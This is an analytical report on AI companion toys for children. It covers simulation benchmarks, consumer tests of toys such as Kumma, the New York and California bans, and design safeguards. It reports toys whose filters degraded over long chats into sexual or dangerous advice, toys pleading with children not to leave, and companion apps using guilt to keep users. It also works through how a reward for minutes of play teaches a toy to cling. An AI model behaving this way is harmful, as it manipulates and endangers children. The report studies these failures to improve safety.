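Cognitive trust had the lowest average, at 2.64, followed by emotional dependence at 2.78. Reality perception, which includes the hamburger example, averaged 2.98. The other three areas (social skills, values, and physical or personal safety) scored between 3.13 and 3.16.

For ages three to six, the trust risk was that the child would treat the companion too much as an authority. Scores on this risk averaged only 2.24, and all six models did poorly even with the least vulnerable users. The scores rate what the companions said, not what children believed, so they suggest that the replies would encourage overtrust but don't show how many children would trust the companion too much.

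The models followed explicit rules better than they handled hints. In scenes about physical danger for the youngest group, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious distress triggers a model's safeguards but subtler signs may not. A tester who tries only alarming statements could therefore miss the harder cases.

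### Whether the companions got worse

Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate how safe companions are. Their main evidence is the share of trials whose running average stays at or above the score on day 1. If *s*₁ is the score on the first day, a trial counts towards the share on day *t* when:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₜ) / *t* ≥ *s*₁

Here is an invented example with four trials and four days.

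| Trial | Daily scores | Average by day 4 | At or above day 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3.00 | Yes |
| B | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.75 | No |
| C | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.25 | Yes |
| D | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 2.75 | No |

Two of the four trials count, or 50%. Trial C is one of them, even though it is risky almost every day. Trial B is the safest, but its score has fallen below where it started.

In the study, the share on day 30 ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o. Each model had 72 trials, so the percentages correspond to 203 of 432 trials overall, or 47%. This does not necessarily mean that about half the companions became less safe.

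But scores that vary without any trend would also bring the share down to roughly half. The share is always 100% on day 1, because each trial is compared with itself. If a companion happens to do unusually well that day, its average will probably fall below that score later, even if it is no worse than before, and if it happens to do badly, its average will probably rise.

Suppose a companion has a 40% chance of scoring 4 on any day, a 30% chance of scoring 3, a 20% chance of scoring 2 and a 10% chance of scoring 1. Its expected score is 3 every day, and no day affects the next. Over many trials, the share would be:

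| Day | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at or above day 1 | 100% | 65% | 49% | 47% | 47% | 46% |

The companion in this example is exactly as safe on day 30 as on day 1, yet its share ends up almost the same as the real study's. The study's share fell more slowly, averaging about 54% over the month compared with 49% in the example. But that could also happen without a trend, if a companion often gets the same score several days in a row.

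The paper's main results are averages for the whole month, so they can't show whether the companions got worse. Average scores for each day would show this much more clearly. Researchers could compare the first ten days with the last ten, or shuffle the order of the days within each trial and recalculate the share. If shuffling made no difference, the fall in the share would not be evidence of decline.

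The measure can also miss a real decline. A trial could start with a 3, average 3.5 over the first 20 days and then score 2 on each of the last ten. Its overall average would be 3, so it would still count as having kept up its first-day score.

The levelling off near day 20 has a similar problem. After that, the share fell by only another 1.39 percentage points, or six trials. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend simulating at least 20 days, which is 140 turns at seven a day. But a running average tends to change less as scores accumulate, because the newest score makes up half of it on day 2 and only a twentieth on day 20. In the example with no trend, the share had almost stopped falling by day 10. A flat curve after day 20 therefore doesn't mean that a companion has shown all its faults, and a 30-day simulation can't show what would happen in the third month.

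The companions may well have got worse over time. The published share just isn't good evidence that they did.

### Why the lowest scores and the latest risks come at different ages

Users aged 19 to 29 got the least safe replies on average, but the risks for adolescents seemed to take longest to appear. The last column of the table shows the share at or above day 1, averaged over the month. Shen and colleagues take a lower figure to mean that a short test would miss more of the risk.

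| Age group | Average safety score | Average share at or above day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 2.91 | 55.3% |
| 7 to 13 | 3.17 | 54.5% |
| 14 to 18 | 3.17 | 51.3% |
| 19 to 29 | 2.64 | 56.1% |

The two columns measure different things. A companion that starts well and gets worse later can have a higher average than one that does badly from the first day. But a short test would reveal the problem with the one that starts badly, while the other would at first look safer than it turns out to be. Shen and colleagues think adolescents' risks build up as they confide more, test boundaries and explore who they are.

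Another, simpler explanation is that groups with better scores have more room to fall. A trial that starts with a 4 is counted as below its first-day score for good after one imperfect day, while a trial that starts with a 0 can never drop below it. Among the youngest users, only three of the 18 trials on reinforcing social norms were still at or above their first-day score on day 30, although this was one of the risks the models handled relatively well.

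The age groups' shares also differ only slightly. Each group had 108 trials, so a share near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The gap between adolescents and adults is about that size and could easily be due to chance.

The companions and the risks also differed between age groups. The youngest users talked to a children's companion called Bobo, those aged 7 to 13 to a study aid, adolescents to an emotional-support companion, and adults to a companion that the researchers had designed to be very human-like. The adults' low scores may therefore have more to do with the companion they talked to than with their age.

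### The simulated children and the automated judge

Simulation lets researchers repeat the same test on every model without exposing children to harmful replies. Shen and colleagues present their simulated users as a way to probe for risks, not as a representative sample of young people.

A language model is an imperfect substitute for a four-year-old. The simulated child uses the companion every day for a month, whereas most of the children with a Cozmo at home stopped using it or used it on and off. The simulated child also doesn't mumble, so the test would miss failures like the toy Gabbo hearing "I'm sad" as "you're sad". Experts helped choose which models simulated which ages, but the paper doesn't compare the simulated conversations with recordings of real children.

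Another model updates the simulated child's feelings after each conversation. If that model tends to predict that children will become dependent on companions, the simulated child may become needier and later scenes harder. The companion could then score worse without having changed. A useful check would be to remove the companion's memories and rerun a late scene. If the companion scored just as badly, its history with the child would not be the cause.

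To check the Judge, three experts scored 100 conversations without seeing its scores. Their agreement with the Judge was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This statistic counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The researchers picked conversations from all five score levels, which probably made agreement higher than it would be on a typical set, since extreme cases are easier to tell apart.

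The Judge agreed with the experts most on clearly safe and clearly unsafe conversations. That supports using it to screen for serious failures, but is less reassuring for the share of trials at or above day 1, where mistaking a 4 for a 3 can change whether a trial counts. OpenAI made the Judge, GPT-4.1, as well as GPT-4o and GPT-5, which had the highest average. The Judge may give higher scores to models whose writing resembles its own. Reporting its agreement with the experts separately for each model would help rule this out.

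### Kumma and the safeguards that weakened

Tests of toys on sale avoid some of these problems because the tester talks to the actual product. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group: FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Curio's rocket Grok, the robot Miko 3 and a small robot called Robot MINI. The makers had added some safeguards, but these varied in quality and sometimes failed completely. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys discouraged them from leaving.

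Kumma had the most serious failures. It gave advice on dangerous household items and, according to Combs (2025), discussed sexual topics in depth in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. Murray and colleagues report that one toy introduced sexual topics the testers hadn't mentioned. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, a law firm's summary of the findings, describes Kumma's safety filters as breaking down over time. Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* quotes PIRG's concerns about three toys in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

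One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. The maker's instructions to behave like a children's toy come at the start, and they may have less influence as the conversation gets longer.

Longer conversations also give a toy more chances to fail, even if its safeguards don't weaken. If a toy gives an unsuitable answer to 5% of risky questions, there is about a 10% chance of at least one bad answer after two questions and a 64% chance after 20. PIRG reported a stronger finding, that the filters themselves became less reliable. The clearest evidence for that would be a comparison of how often each toy refused the same questions early and late in a conversation.

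OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered Kumma, quickly suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy also acted quickly, temporarily stopping sales of the bear and making changes after an internal safety audit. Kumma was back on sale by the following month, and PIRG found that it no longer gave the dangerous and sexual advice from the first test, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

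PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report, along with six other toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that this time the bear cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones. This shows that a maker can fix at least the failures testers have found. But a toy's software can change after a test, so a good result applies only to the version PIRG tested.

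Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, became less reliable as conversations went on. Both gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also given explicit answers the year before. Alilo said at the time that it was carrying out a rigorous review.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have since removed the toys that PIRG flagged, according to Belsky (2026) in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon went further in December, removing many AI toys and introducing the kind of checks it might normally reserve for products like life jackets.

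A toy's safeguards can go off at the wrong time, so blocking more conversations isn't enough to make it safe. In *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, Stan (2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy, so it is unclear who could fix it.

PIRG's testers had single conversations of up to an hour, while the simulated children in Theater-Stage-Judge had at most seven turns a day for a month. The simulation could easily miss safeguard failures that appear only after half an hour of talking. PIRG's tests could miss a toy that uses what it has remembered over several weeks to pressure a child. A better test would include long conversations on many different days, with the toy's memory left on.

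### Common Sense Media's tests and age advice

Common Sense Media tested the AI toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with set questions and free play, and rated the overall risk as unacceptable. Some problems only appear when a tester follows a conversation from one message to the next. When a tester using an account for an eight-year-old made statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for a parent. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and didn't flag the exchange.

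Parents could easily miss such failures. The testers found that alerts could arrive late and that transcripts for parents omitted words without explanation. None of the toys had safeguards against a child becoming too dependent on them. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, it replied, "Of course." Curio, which makes Grem, told CapRadio that it supports clearer industry standards on "emotional safeguards, and independent evaluation" (*Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children*, 2026).

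Only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, whereas Common Sense Media rated 27% of outputs as unsuitable. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of parents and the second is a share of replies. Parents also don't hear everything their child's toy says, and a third of them weren't sure whether it had said anything inappropriate.

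Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged 5 and under and urges caution, or "extreme caution" as Klein reports it, for those aged 6 to 12. But its test accounts were set to ages 6 to 13, so it did not test the toys' replies for the younger group. Its advice for that group rests mainly on what psychologists know about young children, such as their difficulty in telling AI from a person and their need for hands-on play. That is a good reason for parents to be careful, but it doesn't show that a five-year-old would be harmed or that a six-year-old would be much safer.

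## New York's ban on AI chatbot toys and other laws

Tests of Kumma and similar toys helped persuade lawmakers in two US states to ban the sale of such toys for several years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. It takes effect 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027, and expires five years later. California's ban became law in September.

### Which toys New York bans

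New York's law bans making, selling, exchanging, distributing or holding for sale a "chatbot toy" in the state. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, notes that the ban applies to online and physical shops but comes too late for the 2026 holiday season.

Working out which toys count takes three statutes. The ban itself, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with an "AI companion" embedded in it or integrated with it. The meaning of "children's toy" comes from federal law, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*: a product that its manufacturer designs or intends for play by a child of 12 or younger. The meaning of "AI companion" comes from an older state law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). It is a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like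 relationship by:

- keeping information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged
- asking questions about emotions that the user did not prompt
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters

The word "and" joins these conditions, so a toy has to meet all of them. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) describes the ban as covering toys with built-in chatbots that talk to children over the internet, but the ban is narrower than that suggests. A toy that talks with a child at length but never asks how the child feels apparently would not be covered. The statute does not mention the internet, so a toy that runs its model offline could be.

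Hochul's office justified the ban partly by pointing to toys that discussed sex or suggested where to find matches. The law doesn't define banned toys by either behavior, so a storytelling bear with no memory could give the same answers and still be sold, at least under this law.

The age limit also leaves room for argument, because some makers put "13+" on toys that they advertise with pictures of much younger children.

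The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proving that anyone was hurt. However, the enforcement clause mentions only "operators", meaning businesses that operate or provide the AI companion in a toy. This clearly includes a company that sells a toy and runs its chatbot, but may not include a shop that only sells the toy. That could make it hard to act against toys whose makers nobody can trace.

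The older law's definition also leaves out customer-service bots, businesses' internal tools, and systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency or for research or technical assistance. A toy maker might try to use the last exclusion by marketing a companion as a homework aid.

### Toys already at home and apps on a phone

Families can keep the toys they have, since the ban doesn't cover owning or using one. It doesn't require companies to switch off toys they have already sold. It also doesn't cover a companion app on a phone, unless the app is integrated with a toy.

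A second New York law covers both. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and it starts on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to generative AI that holds a conversation in speech or writing. It lists 12 features that a company may not offer to users in New York unless it has checked that they are adults. Among other things, a companion talking to a child may not:

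- suggest that it is alive or feels human emotions
- imply that it has a personal relationship with the child, or is an authority figure
- flatter the child or make emotional appeals
- ask unprompted questions about the child's emotions
- use personal or health information that the child gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
- encourage the child to keep their conversations secret

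Bondu's claim to be "real as your friend" would break these rules, as would Miko 3's statement that chatting made it happy. "Please don't go!" would probably break them too, because it is an emotional appeal.

The rules could also spoil pretend play. The ban on seeming alive extends to fictional characters, so a toy dinosaur that pretended to fall asleep might break it. The Cambridge researchers criticised Gabbo for being bad at pretend play, and its maker would now have a legal reason not to improve this. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

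The memory rule is unusually strict about what a companion can use, but it doesn't limit what the company stores. It might forbid a line like the robot Hero's "I know you like sheep", depending on whether a favourite animal counts as a personal matter. The companion might be allowed to use facts that a parent typed in, because the rule covers only information from the user.

Violations can cost up to $25,000 each. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The state could therefore sometimes undo what a model has learned from thousands of children's conversations, which parents can't do themselves.

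The two New York laws overlap. From January, the October law forbids a companion to ask a child unprompted questions about emotions. From February, the other law forbids shops to sell chatbot toys, which it defines as toys whose companion asks such questions, remembers the child and discusses personal matters. Read literally, the ban applies only to toys that would already be illegal to operate as designed. It would still be useful, because the state could stop a sale before any child used the toy. A court might also read the definition more loosely.

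### California's ban on AI toys

Reports about California's Senate Bill 867 differ, mostly because the bill changed in the legislature. The bill's record, CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), shows that the Secretary of State chaptered it (filed it as law) on 10 September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online the same day.

The first draft of the California bill, the Senate's *Toys* (2025), covered toys for children aged 12 or younger. Later versions raised the age limit to under 18, and the final one lowered it to under 16. The sponsor's office confused the two later limits in Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, which gives the limit as under 16 in two places and under 18 in another.

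The final text of the California law has an end date, 1 January 2031, but no start date. The state's laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted, so this one should start on 1 January 2027. That fits the four-year pause its supporters advertised. In early December, Belsky (2026), in *When a toy becomes a friend*, still described the pause as yet to come.

| | New York's toy ban | California's SB 867 |
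|---|---|---|
| Became law | 24 November 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Starts | 22 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ends | February 2032 | 1 January 2031 |
| Toys covered | For children of 12 or younger | For children under 16 |
| Chatbots covered | Must have memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Must give human-like replies and be capable of meeting social needs |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | The same civil liability as under the state's chatbot law |

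California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, including whether it can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A talkative toy that never asks about feelings could therefore be legal in New York but illegal in California. California also considers how companies market a toy, though a "13+" label makes no difference because the age limit is 16. Like New York's ban, SB 867 doesn't cover phone apps, because a toy has to be a physical product. It also exempts ordinary smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir up emotions.

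### California's rules for chatbots that stay on sale

SB 867 borrows its definition from SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, which was enacted on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). SB 243 regulates chatbots rather than banning them. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies must watch for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to outside help, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit content from children.

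TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots* adds that the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and that users who can show a violation injured them may sue. Chatbots must remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI. This may help a teenager who chats all evening, but a four-year-old who plays with a toy for 20 minutes at a time will never hear the reminder if the clock restarts with each session.

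Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, says it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. ABC News reports that California legislation from the same month requires developers to assess a model's risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

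### A toy that changes after it is sold

Suppose a company sells a storytelling bear in New York in March 2027. The bear has no memory and doesn't ask about feelings, so it is legal. In June, the company sends out a software update that makes the bear remember the child, ask whether she is lonely and beg her not to leave.

The toy ban would stop the company from selling more of these bears, but it might not apply to those already sold. The attorney general could argue that the update counts as manufacturing a chatbot toy because it puts an AI companion into a children's toy, but a court would have to decide. SB 867 has the same gap, although the bear might have been illegal under that bill from the start if it could already sustain a relationship.

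New York's October law would cover the update because it applies to what a companion does in each conversation, no matter when the company sold it. It would also apply if nobody had written the new lines and the model had learned from other children that begging keeps them playing. SB 243 would help only if the bear also broke one of that law's narrower rules.

| Law | Content | Data | Emotional design | Harmful update to a toy already sold |
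|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York toy ban | No | Only as part of the definition | Only as part of the definition | Unclear |
| California SB 867 | No | No | Only as part of the definition | Unclear |
| California SB 243 | Self-harm and sexual content | No | Disclosure and break reminders | Only if it breaks a listed rule |
| New York October law | Self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and sexual content | Limits use of older personal information | Yes, in detail | Yes, if the new behaviour is on the list |

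None of the four laws in the table requires a company to retest a toy after an update or compare it with the version it first sold. California's new audits could do this, depending on how often they happen and whether an update triggers one.

The four laws also do very little about overtrust. A toy can wrongly tell a child that an octopus has two hearts without breaking any of them. The most relevant rule is the October law's ban on posing as an authority figure, which might stop a toy from calling itself a teacher but wouldn't make its answers more accurate.

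### The case for a pause and the case against

Supporters of the bans argue that young children are using a product nobody understands well, and that testers have already found it behaving in ways no toy should. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's ban in the state senate, says the pause gives the state time to study the toys' effects and develop safeguards. Padilla makes a similar argument in California, where SB 867 passed the state senate 39–0 and the assembly 74–1.

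The known failures are good evidence that some toys were unfit for sale. The evidence of lasting harm is much weaker, and some of what supporters cite comes from older users of other products. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, describes a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot. That chatbot was not in a toy, so SB 867 would not have covered it.

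Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued against the bill shortly before it passed. His main objection in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) is that a ban "removes the conditions under which evidence can be gathered". A short laboratory study can't show how a year of ordinary use affects a child, and researchers can study ordinary use only if families have the toys, so on this view we would know little more by 2031 than we do now.

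Hinduja also objects that a ban treats careful companies like careless ones. SB 867 would ban a toy that gives parents transcripts, deletes recordings after 90 days and has working parental controls, along with a toy that does none of this. *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), testimony from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, also warns that the bill would discourage investment and deny children technology that might benefit them. This is a fair criticism of SB 867, but it applies less to New York, where a maker could keep selling a toy by leaving out the emotional questions.

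Hinduja cites Kumma as an example of a better approach, because its maker fixed the toy within weeks of bad publicity. But the Alilo bunny gave testers explicit answers two years in a row, so publicity doesn't work on every company. Hinduja would add enforceable standards, which might work on the companies that publicity doesn't change.

Hinduja's point about phones is better supported. In a national survey by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, three in five US teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those reported at least one harmful experience. A child who can't have an AI toy may talk to an app instead. New York's October law and SB 243 deal with apps, but SB 867 does not.

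### Whether research could continue

Researchers can study a toy without mass sales. The Cambridge team observed only 14 children with Gabbo, and the Dutch team gave families the Cozmo robots it studied. Supplying the toys can produce better evidence, because researchers can randomly choose which children get one. Families who buy a toy differ from those who don't, and it is hard to separate those differences from the toy's effects.

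Years of ordinary use are harder to study this way. The researchers who revisited Luka after four years relied on families who had bought it. But selling toys doesn't by itself lead to research. The Cambridge review found no studies of young children with the current generation of AI toys, although several were already on sale.

Researchers could compare children in states with and without bans, but the comparison would probably not be very informative. Suppose 15% of children would own an AI toy without a ban and 5% with one. The average difference between the two groups would then be only a tenth of the toy's effect on a child who owns it, which would be hard to detect.

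The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) would have required state officials to report within four years on the toys' educational value, on attachment and dependency, on whether the toys replace human company, and on how the effects vary with a child's stage of development. The final version dropped the study and kept the ban. SB 867 doesn't require a study either, so both states have allowed time for research without assigning anyone to do it.

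Neither ban clearly exempts academic studies. Researchers in either state can observe families who already own a toy, since owning and using one remain legal. Giving toys to new families is riskier in New York because its law, unlike California's, uses the word "distribute", which could include handing them out free. Both states forbid manufacture, which could affect a university that builds its own talking robot. California exempts bots used only for "internal research", but it is unclear whether that covers a trial in people's homes.

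New York's October law may hinder studies of memory more than the ban does. The experiment with Hero compared a robot that remembered children between sessions with one that didn't. Hero followed a script, so the law would not apply to it. But a team that repeated the experiment with a generative model would give children a companion that uses personal information from earlier sessions. The law makes no exception for research of this kind in New York, though the team could run the same study in London.

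## Safeguards for a companion that adapts to the child

Suppose a company is developing Pip, a talking stuffed fox for children aged five to eight, and plans to sell it where such toys are still legal. Pip remembers the child, picks stories to suit her and gets software updates. The company could protect children before Pip goes on sale, in the first weeks at home, when the software changes, after months of use, and when the service ends.

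The table shows how well the evidence supports each safeguard. "Tested with children" means researchers have used the safeguard with children, which doesn't always show that it protects them. "Inferred" means evidence about something similar suggests it would help. "Only proposed" means people have recommended it but apparently not tried it.

| Stage | Safeguard | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | A trial with children | Tested with children |
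| Before sale | A label naming the model and its guardrails | Only proposed |
| Before sale | Rewarding the software for learning | Tested with children |
| Before sale | Fixed goodbyes that the software can't change | Inferred |
| Before sale | Limits on claims of friendship | Inferred |
| First weeks | Memory that the family can see and erase | Tested with children, in part |
| First weeks | Saying when an answer is uncertain | Inferred |
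| First weeks | Sending the child to a trusted adult | Only proposed |
| First weeks | Specialists reading conversations | Tested with children |
| First weeks | Summaries and alerts for parents | Only proposed |
| Updates | Repeating the safety tests | Inferred |
| Long use | Tests over many days for each age | Inferred |
| Long use | Incident reports | Inferred |
| End of service | Notice, money for servers and a planned goodbye | Inferred |

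### Before sale: a trial and a label

The University of Cambridge researchers urge manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. Their sessions with Gabbo support this advice, since 14 children exposed several serious faults within minutes.

A trial with 14 children is likely to miss rare problems. It has a 77% chance of revealing a fault that would occur with one child in ten, but only a 13% chance of revealing one that would occur with one child in a hundred. Pip's maker would also need adult testers to look for rare but dangerous replies, such as advice on finding matches. The trial takes time and exposes a few children to an unfinished toy, so an adult should be ready to stop it.

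Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote the Cambridge report, told Dezeen that designers should ask how a child would play with the toy together with a parent or sibling. Pip's trial should therefore include some sessions in which two children and an adult all talk at once.

Emily Goodacre, the other author, suggested to Spichak that packaging should carry something like a nutrition label, listing the toy's training data, guardrails and underlying model. The model can affect what a toy tells children. Spichak describes toys from Miiloo, which run on the Chinese model DeepSeek, scolding children who ask why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. But few parents could judge a toy by the name of its model, and a printed label may be out of date after the first update. A label might be more useful to parents if it listed the version the company tested and the ages of the children in the tests.

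The companies that supply the models could also restrict who uses them. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, a summary of the Cambridge report that the charity co-produced, recommends that suppliers give access only to developers who can demonstrate ethical design. Suppliers can act quickly. OpenAI took a day to suspend Kumma's maker, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. However, a toy maker that loses access can switch to a model it runs itself, which no supplier can cut off.

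### What the software should learn from the child

Pip could adapt through reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and gradually favours those with higher rewards. Pip's developers have to decide what to reward and which actions to allow.

Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, tested this with 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. Over three months, the children in two of the three groups swapped stories with the robot Tega in six to eight weekly sessions. For one group of 22, Tega learned which books to choose for each child, using this reward:

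reward = ½ × engagement + ½ × learning

Engagement and learning were each scored on a scale from −100 to 100. The engagement score depended on how lively the child's face was and whether she answered the robot's questions. The learning score depended on the phrases she used when she retold the story, with the top score for new words in grammar at or above her level. The engagement score was included to stop the robot from always choosing the hardest book.

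Before and after, the children chose which of four pictures matched each unfamiliar word from the stories. Scores rose from 26% correct to 49% for children with the adaptive robot, from 25% to 39% for those whose robot followed a fixed list of books, and from 21% to 25% for those with no robot.

Tega's software could change only the difficulty of the stories. Greetings and goodbyes were the same in both robot groups, so Tega could not learn to be clingy, even though half its reward was for engagement. But no group had a robot rewarded for minutes of play, so the study can't show how much safer it is to reward learning.

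Tega also learned slowly. Its choices were still changing after eight sessions because each combination of the child's mood and sentence type had come up fewer than four times on average. A company that wants faster results will be tempted to pool data from thousands of children, which a parent can't inspect or undo.

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) based the robot's reward on the difficulty of its maths games and the child's mistakes, not on minutes of use or engagement. They put the robot, called Kiwi, in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven for about six weeks. Each game earned a reward equal to its difficulty level, from 1 to 5, if the child made no more than five mistakes. With a sixth mistake the reward turned negative, so a level-4 game earned −4. The children's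 maths improved, but the study had no comparison group.

A second reward was meant to make Kiwi give no more help than a child needed. When the child made five mistakes or fewer, it was:

reward = 5 − (level of help) ÷ (1 + mistakes + requests for help)

With the lowest level of help, the robot's reward is 5 − 1 = 4 if a child makes no mistakes and asks for nothing, and 5 − ¼ = 4.75 if a child makes three mistakes. Read literally, the formula gives the robot slightly more reward when a child struggles. The difference is small, but it shows why someone other than the designer should check even a well-meant reward for side effects.

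Other robots have learned from engagement alone. *Learning on the Job* (2022) describes a museum guide called Lindsey, which estimated visitors' engagement from video and learned what raised it. That seems fairly harmless in a museum, where visitors leave when they have seen enough. A companion in a child's bedroom has many more chances to learn what stops the child from leaving.

### How a reward for minutes teaches a toy to cling

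Suppose a session with Pip normally lasts 20 minutes, and a farewell like "Please don't go, I'll be lonely" adds six minutes on average. If the reward is one point per minute, the two farewells earn:

- plain goodbye: 20 points
- clinging goodbye: 20 + 6 = 26 points

After trying both often enough, the software will learn to cling, though nobody told it to. If the developers subtract a penalty *p* whenever Pip clings, the plain goodbye earns more when 26 − *p* < 20, so *p* must be more than 6. With a penalty of 7, for example, clinging earns 19 and the plain goodbye earns 20.

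That assumes the developers can recognise every clinging line. If their software catches only half of them, the average penalty is *p*/2, so *p* has to be more than 12.

A penalty larger than the average gain from clinging can also fail to protect the child who most needs it. Suppose clinging adds two minutes for each of three children and 18 minutes for a fourth, so the average is still six. With a penalty of 7, Pip loses 5 points by clinging to any of the first three (2 − 7 = −5) but gains 11 by clinging to the fourth (18 − 7 = 11). If Pip learns separately for each child, it will stop clinging to the children who leave easily and keep clinging to the one who finds leaving hardest.

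Adding learning to the reward only partly discourages clinging. If minutes make up half the reward, as engagement did for Tega, clinging still earns three extra points unless it reduces learning.

It would be safer not to let Pip choose how to say goodbye. A person could write a few short goodbyes for Pip to use at random, and the reward could exclude anything that happens after the child says she is leaving. Pip might still learn to delay that moment, for example by ending every story on a cliffhanger, so it would be better not to reward Pip for minutes of use at all. The company would give up an easy measure of success, and perhaps some sales.

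There is good evidence that companion apps can keep adults engaged by using emotional pressure when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps in 1,200 conversations in which software played the user and said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the app replied with a tactic such as guilt or a teasing hint of something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

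People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so extra minutes are a poor sign that a child is having fun. The tactics also made adults more inclined to quit the app, which gives companies some reason not to use them. This incentive may protect children less, because a five-year-old doesn't decide whether to cancel the subscription.

### Warmth without false claims

The Cambridge researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. Combs reports that PIRG, the consumer group that tested Kumma, goes further and says AI toys should be "neither designed nor marketed as emotional companions for children". Current toys encourage friendship. According to CapRadio, the toys agreed when testers said "I think you're my best friend," and one line they used was "I really look forward to our chats."

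Some evidence suggests that such limits would change how children feel. In the Dutch research on robots, children felt less friendship with a robot that was open about being a machine. That may or may not protect them. Some of the friendship may have been harmless fun, and losing it is a drawback.

Banning every expression of feeling would also ruin pretend play. One of the ten parents Oh and colleagues interviewed suggested a better rule. He would accept a character being sad because it got hurt in the adventure, but not a chatbot that seemed depressed and took the children out of the game. By this rule, Pip couldn't be sad that the child is going to dinner but could play a dragon that weeps over its stolen treasure, though New York's October law may forbid that too.

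This rule works because the dragon's tears affect only the story, while Pip saying it is lonely would give the child a reason to skip dinner. If she steps out of the game and asks whether Pip really gets sad, Pip should say no. A language model will sometimes misjudge whether she is asking within the game or outside it, and young children may not always know which they mean.

Gibson's suggested reply to "I love you", with its offer of a hug, fits the rule well, though it is still untested.

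### Whether a cold reply does harm

Gabbo answered a five-year-old's "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. Nobody has measured whether replies like this hurt children, or for how long. A child who was only playing may find the reply funny or ignore it, but another may feel rejected, as Andrew did when the storytelling robot ELLA misheard him.

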